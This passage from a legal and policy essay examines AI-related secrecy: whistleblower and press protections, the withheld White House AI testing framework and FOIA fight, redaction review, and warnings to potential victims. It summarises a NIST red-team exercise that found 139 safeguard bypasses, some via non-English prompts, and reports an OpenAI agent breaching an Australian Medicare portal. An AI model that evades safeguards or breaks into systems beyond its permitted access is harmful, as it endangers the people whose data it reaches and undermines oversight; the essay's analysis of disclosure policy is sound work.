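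Courts apply the six-factor test only after a disclosure, and the final ruling can take years. Halet leaked the documents in 2012 and won in 2023. An engineer deciding whether to speak has to guess how judges will eventually weigh the factors.

### Newspapers that print a secret

Journalists usually have not promised anyone that they will keep the information secret. In October 1975 a Virginia newspaper, the *Virginian-Pilot*, accurately reported that a state commission was investigating a particular judge. State law made such inquiries confidential and made it a crime to reveal them, and a court fined the publisher $500.

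In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the newspaper publisher's conviction. Virginia had argued that secrecy encouraged complaints, protected judges from unfounded ones and preserved confidence in the courts. The justices accepted these interests as legitimate but held that they did not justify punishing an outsider for printing the truth about a public matter. They said the state could protect its inquiries by controlling its own staff and procedures. The Court left open whether the state could punish a commission member who disclosed the information, or someone who had obtained it illegally.

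If an American AI regulator secretly investigated a developer, a newspaper that learned of the inquiry could almost certainly report it. Ireland has a rule on final reports from its consumer regulator that, on its widest reading, would cover journalists. A similar rule would be hard to enforce against a journalist in the United States.

*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) concerned illegally obtained information. During a dispute over teachers' pay in Pennsylvania, an unknown person intercepted a mobile phone call between two union officials, one of whom said that if the school board did not move, they would have to "blow off their front porches". Someone left a tape of the call in the mailbox of a local opponent of the union, who gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host. Vopper broadcast it, and the officials sued under federal and state wiretapping laws, which prohibited disclosing an intercepted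 call as well as intercepting one.

The Court ruled for the broadcaster by six votes to three. Vopper had taken no part in the interception, and the subject was of public concern. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the way to deter eavesdropping was to punish the eavesdropper. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote in dissent that the ruling would make people afraid to speak freely on the telephone. Publishing leaked incident reports could similarly make engineers afraid to write candid ones.

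The ruling was narrower than the vote suggests. Stevens expressly left open whether the law could punish the disclosure of trade secrets or "domestic gossip". Justices Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, whose votes were needed for a majority, stressed that the call had contained a threat of violence, which its speakers had little legitimate interest in keeping private. Reporting that a model helps attackers is close to disclosing such a threat, but publishing a developer's secret training method is much closer to the trade secret question Stevens left open. The California Supreme Court partly answered that question in 2003. It held that a court could order a website operator to remove a trade secret, the code for unlocking DVDs, if the operator knew that somebody had obtained the code improperly and the code concerned no public issue. By then the code had spread so widely that a lower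 court decided it was no longer secret.

Journalists have less certainty in Europe. In *Stoll v. Switzerland* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights upheld an 800-franc fine on a reporter who had quoted an ambassador's confidential document on compensation for Holocaust victims. The subject was clearly of public interest, but the judges thought that the articles were sensational and that the document's secrecy was worth protecting. Britain and Ireland also have secrecy offences that can apply to the press, and a court order against someone else may restrict what an English newspaper can publish.

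An American journalist is at more risk for refusing to name a source than for publishing. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that the Constitution does not excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury, and in 2005 Judith Miller of The New York Times spent 85 days in jail for refusing to testify. Most states have laws that protect journalists' sources, but there is no general federal law that does so. A reporter who lawfully publishes an article based on a file leaked from an AI developer could therefore still be jailed for refusing to say who provided it.

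### When the secret could enable an attack

No American ruling gives a newspaper an unlimited right to print instructions for causing mass harm. In 1931 the Supreme Court suggested that a government could block publication of troop ships' sailing dates in wartime. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had relied on interviews and unclassified material. The government dropped the case six months later, after another newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order.

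Congress has also made it a crime to teach someone how to make or use a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, if the teacher intends the information to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that the particular person receiving it plans to use it in one. A newspaper that printed prompts that get a model to produce an attack plan would rarely meet either condition. If the material related to national defence, prosecutors could consider the Espionage Act of 1917. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty under that Act in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose secret documents, so no appeal court decided whether the Constitution protects a publisher in his position.

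The case for punishment is strongest when someone discloses a working method of attack before its targets have been able to protect themselves. Nobody can recall the method once it is online, and victims such as hospitals have no say in the decision to publish it. A newspaper can tell readers that the model is dangerous without printing what to type into it. Punishing only the official who leaked the method may also leave the most damaging act unpunished, because the official told one reporter, while publication makes the method available to every attacker. The reasoning in *Bartnicki*, that the law should pursue the original wrongdoer, is less persuasive when that person cannot be traced and the harm comes from publication.

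The name of a person who reports an incident in confidence has a similar claim to protection. The public seldom needs the name to judge the warning, and Stanley Adams went to prison after Roche identified him from the European Commission's documents. The EU directive requires member countries to penalise anyone who breaches its duty to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. LawAI notes that SB 53 imposes no such duty on the authorities that receive whistleblowers' reports. Unlike most secrecy offences, a penalty for officials who expose informants encourages people to speak.

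But somebody has to decide what counts as a working method. The developer and the agency know most about it, and both may prefer to call an embarrassing transcript dangerous. A company can easily deny a finding published without its evidence, and a hospital's security staff may need the details to test their own defences. MacLean's employer insisted that his disclosure threatened aviation security, yet it dropped its policy of cancelling missions as soon as the public heard of it. A journalist who faced prison for misjudging how much detail to publish might leave out the warning as well.

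A name in an incident report can itself be newsworthy, for example when the report's author is an executive who falsified it. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the US Supreme Court overturned an award of damages against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name, which the police had mistakenly left in their press room. After that ruling, an American court would be slow to punish a newspaper for naming an engineer whose identity an official had carelessly disclosed.

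On balance, the argument for punishment is convincing for people who accepted a duty of secrecy and then release an informant's name or a method of exploiting an unrepaired flaw. It is much weaker for outsiders. At best, an offence covering journalists might survive in court if it applied only to publishing a usable method while knowing that it was usable and that the flaw was still open. Few editors would want to publish such a method, so the offence would prevent little, but it might still worry many of them.

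### How the five leakers would fare

The table assumes that each leaker acts honestly and that the prompts still work.

| Leaker | Tells a public authority | Gives the finding to a newspaper | Releases the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | Protected if reporting a breach of law | US: dismissal and a lawsuit; Europe: may be protected | Little protection |
| Outside evaluator | Immune from US trade secrets claims if reporting a breach of law; retaliation covered in the EU only | Depends on the contract | Little protection |
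| Regulator's official | Usually protected | US federal: may be protected from dismissal; Ireland: prosecution unless it is a protected disclosure | Prosecution possible |
| Second agency's official | Usually protected | Same as above where that law applies | Prosecution possible |
| Journalist | No restriction | US: protected; Europe: usually protected | Untested |

If the American employee and the federal official both tell a reporter that they believe hospitals are in danger, the Whistleblower Protection Act could save the official's job, but private-sector laws rarely help the employee. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had dismissed for talking to a Seattle newspaper about Boeing's financial controls, because Sarbanes-Oxley protected reports to managers, federal agencies and Congress but not to the press.

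Specialists disagree on whether AI law should protect employees who go public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them after official channels have failed or when the danger is imminent, but never for disclosing classified information. Two of those colleagues, Ganz and Koch, decline to recommend such a rule in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), a guide published the same month, because it would be unprecedented in the United States. There is a precedent for federal officials, as MacLean's case shows, and a conditional rule would require less of employers than the 1989 Act requires of the government.

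American evaluators have less protection than European ones. LawAI found that evaluators in California have no protection from retaliation, even for helping a government investigation. If an American evaluator has negotiated a right to publish its findings, that clause may protect its researchers more than any whistleblower law now in force.

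## Who checks that the secrecy is justified?

Too much can stay secret without anyone breaking a rule, because whoever holds the information usually decides whether it is confidential. Irish AI regulators can declare a whole class of documents confidential, and developers often control what evaluators' reports may reveal. In 2026 the White House withheld the rules of its programme for testing advanced models. People outside the government have few ways to force a review of such a decision.

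### The White House testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It told security agencies to develop a classified benchmark for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to such models before anyone else. "Trusted partners" could then use the models before their general release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed to obtain the framework's text, points out that the order classified the benchmark but not the framework.

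Officials finished the framework by the start of August. One acknowledged that it was unclassified but told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The White House briefed invited companies on 4 August, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that companies without an invitation remained uninformed.

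Neither the government nor the developers have to publish a review's results, or even say whether one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". Outsiders could not tell what standard the model had to meet.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework would keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told her that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

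Many critics made the same distinction. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework but asked it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that an evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, which a secret evaluation cannot do.

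Protect Democracy's complaint makes the argument most relevant to safety. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. But evaluators trying to prevent a repeat cannot know whether the government tests for the same failure, or whether their own fixes conflict with its requirements.

A commentary in Semafor was less concerned about the secrecy. It accepted that nobody would trust a secret test for cars or medicines, but said the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which could help with both attack and defence. A government would want to keep that private anyway. The commentary also said officials probably had little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

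That is a good reason to hide benchmark questions, thresholds and some results, since an adversary could use them to work out what American agencies can do, but a poor reason to hide how officials choose trusted partners. A software company left off the list cannot find out why, and it has to compete with companies that can use a powerful model before the model is released.

### What the lawsuit produced

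Protect Democracy requested the records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

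Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages and claimed that it could not release any part of them.

| Withheld | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
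| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

The government's claim about the framework is hard to reconcile with what its official said in August. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. To classify something, an official must determine that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage, as the D.C. Circuit (2025) explained in another case. Either someone classified the framework after August or the official was wrong. American rules allow officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but prohibit them from doing so to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

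It is also doubtful that the exemption for internal deliberations applies. It mainly protects advice that officials give before a decision, and in 1975 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to rules that an agency already follows as its "working law". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told Mitchell that final agency decisions were "textbook public records". The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not law, and it claims a separate privilege for the President's communications. But developers have reason to treat the framework as more than voluntary. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models worldwide within ninety minutes.

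The government's case for secrecy is probably strongest for the names of the trusted partners. It says the names come from confidential customer lists, and publishing them would tell hackers which companies to break into for early access to a powerful model. Neither concern applies to the criteria for choosing the partners.

By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October two Democratic senators asked the administration how far industry had influenced the framework. Once their party takes control of Congress in January, a committee could subpoena the text. The earlier *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked for an unclassified account of the administration's policy on access to models, with a classified annex if necessary. Officials could publish the framework in the same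 way.

### Government test results that nobody published

Secrecy about results can be harder to challenge than secrecy about rules, because outsiders may not know that the results exist. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia, as part of a programme run by NIST, the US standards agency, with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, they could get information about joining terrorist groups from Meta's Llama model by writing to it in languages such as Russian and Gujarati.

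NIST never published the report. Several anonymous sources familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

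It was reasonable to withhold the details of the 139 methods, since some of them might still have worked. The same reason didn't apply to a summary, which would have helped companies protect themselves when using these systems. Nothing required officials to publish either one or to explain why they hadn't.

The same thing may now be happening on a larger scale. In June 2026 officials, including the National Cyber Director, told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main testing body for AI models, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the administration in *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let the center publish where possible. He pointed out that its reports on security flaws in models from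 the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them. In November the center was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some of its findings may be too dangerous to release, but under a general halt nobody has to decide which ones.

### Who can ask for a review

Several checks could expose unjustified secrecy, but the public can start only some of them.

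| Check | Example | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for each redaction | FRONTIER Act, sections 4(f) and 5(m) | Automatic when a developer redacts |
| Unredacted copy for the regulator | FRONTIER Act, section 4(f) | Automatic when a developer redacts |
| Review of a disputed redaction | FRONTIER Act, section 5(j) | Federal officials and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Appeal to a court | US Freedom of Information Act | Anyone whose request the agency refused |
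| Public-interest test | UK Freedom of Information Act | Anyone who requests a record |
| Expiry date | US classification rules | Automatic, and anyone may ask for an earlier review |
| Yearly totals | FRONTIER Act, section 4(l) | Automatic |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would publish a redacted version of its auditor's assessment and describe and justify each redaction. The auditor would send the assessment directly to the Under Secretary of Commerce. If the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the unredacted text in private. The U.S. House text does not specify what follows the review, but a developer that redacted more than section 5(m) allows would have violated section 5(j) and could be fined.

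A journalist or customer could not request a review. They could write to their state's attorney general, but that would help only if the office had opted in. The auditor, which knows best what was redacted, could not request a review either. It could refer the developer to the Attorney General for breaking section 5, but that might annoy the developer, its client.

The review also covers only these assessments. A developer could redact its safety framework or its report on a new model under section 4, and the Under Secretary would get the full copy, but no official would have to decide whether the redactions were proper. Rep. Lori Trahan is reworking the bill, as Lau and colleagues note, so she could still extend the review to these documents and let the public request a review.

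Anyone refused records under the Freedom of Information Act can sue, and the government must then justify withholding them. But judges give considerable weight to officials' predictions about national security, and the process can take years. *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (Cato Institute, 2026) describes a researcher's request for a legal analysis of a proposed digital currency. He filed it in November 2022, the Justice Department refused it in 2025, and his 2026 lawsuit was dismissed the same year. After a delay that long, an AI model might be several generations out of date. The FRONTIER Act would also exempt the auditors' assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, which would remove the ordinary route to court for obtaining them.

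British officials who rely on the exemption for commercial interests, among others, must still release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Most American exemptions have no such test. Anyone the officials refuse can complain for free to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator. There would be a strong case under the test for releasing a finding that a model helps attackers. But information that a developer supplied in confidence may fall under a separate exemption, where the public interest matters only in deciding whether the developer could enforce the confidence.

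Existing time limits on secrecy are too long to help much. American officials normally classify information for 10 years and can choose up to 25, and the exemption for internal deliberations lapses after 25 years. It would make more sense for secrecy over AI reports to end with an event, such as the repair of a flaw or the release of a model. Section 5(m) has no such rule, so a developer would not have to restore a passage once the reason for removing it had gone.

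Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress and the President would receive yearly totals of incidents, but not of redactions, from 2028. The totals would not have to be published. Yearly totals cannot show that a particular secret was unjustified, but a count of the redactions the Under Secretary had reviewed and rejected would better indicate whether developers were hiding too much.

### One report, line by line

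Suppose that a licensed auditor examines the developer in the running example, and that the model is already on sale. The auditor's report includes four lines:

1. The model completed 31 of 40 tasks in a test of hacking skill.
2. These prompts produced working steps for attacking a named hospital software product, which still has the flaw.
3. An engineer, whom the report names, warned a manager in March.
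4. The filter that should block such requests failed in most trials.

Section 5(m) permits redactions "only to the extent reasonably necessary" to protect certain interests. The table applies its grounds to each line.

| Line | Trade secrets | Cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Risk-prevention mechanisms | Privacy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Weak, as customers can test the model | Weak | No | No | Publish |
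| Attack method | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | No | Remove the prompts and product name until the repair |
| Engineer's name | No | No | No | Yes | Remove the name, keep the warning |
| Poor safeguards | No | Only for details that help someone defeat the filter | Arguable | No | Publish the finding, remove those details |

The score would be a harder case if the model were unreleased, because competitors might then learn something from it that they could not measure themselves. Even so, the developer could publish a range. The privacy ground covers only a "clearly unwarranted" invasion, so it would protect the engineer better than an executive who had ordered staff to ignore the warning. Section 4 has no privacy ground, so if the same name appeared in a document published under that section, the developer could take it out only if another law required its removal.

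The fourth line would cause the most argument, because a developer could claim that any statement about a faulty filter exposes its "risk-prevention mechanisms", and a lenient reviewer might agree. But that ground is for protecting the mechanism, and hiding its failure mainly protects the developer's reputation. Customers need to know about the failure to decide whether to keep using the model. If the filter is still broken, the developer has a fair argument for delaying disclosure briefly, though attackers may discover the weakness by trying.

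If officials treated this report as the White House treated its framework, they would withhold all four lines because one of them is dangerous. Deciding line by line takes more work, but readers would learn that a widely available model is good at hacking, that its filter does not work and that an engineer had said so.

### Warning people at risk

A careful review of redactions takes weeks, but a hospital facing an attack may have only hours, and it cannot request a report that it doesn't know exists. Somebody who has read the report must therefore be free to warn the hospital, or the secrecy duty will protect the attacker as well as the developer.

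The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Telling the police is not always enough to protect a victim. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained him. Nobody warned her or her family, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even though what patients say is normally confidential.

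An exception for warnings carries risks, because an official may raise a false alarm or pass on enough detail for someone to copy the attack. An AI law could adopt the limits that apply to warnings by England's health investigators. It could also state that the official does not need the developer's consent and will not be prosecuted for an honest mistake.

An exception to a secrecy duty helps only if the information reaches someone willing to use it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". There is no sign that a secrecy rule caused the delay, so an exception would not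 have brought the news any sooner.

The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for reports to the Under Secretary and the police, but Section 4 does not require a developer to notify an organisation that its model has broken into. It is unclear whether a breach with minor effects would count as a critical safety incident, because the bill includes "loss of control" of a model without defining it. If an agent copied an American hospital's records and hurt nobody, the hospital might learn of it only if the developer or an official chose to disclose it.
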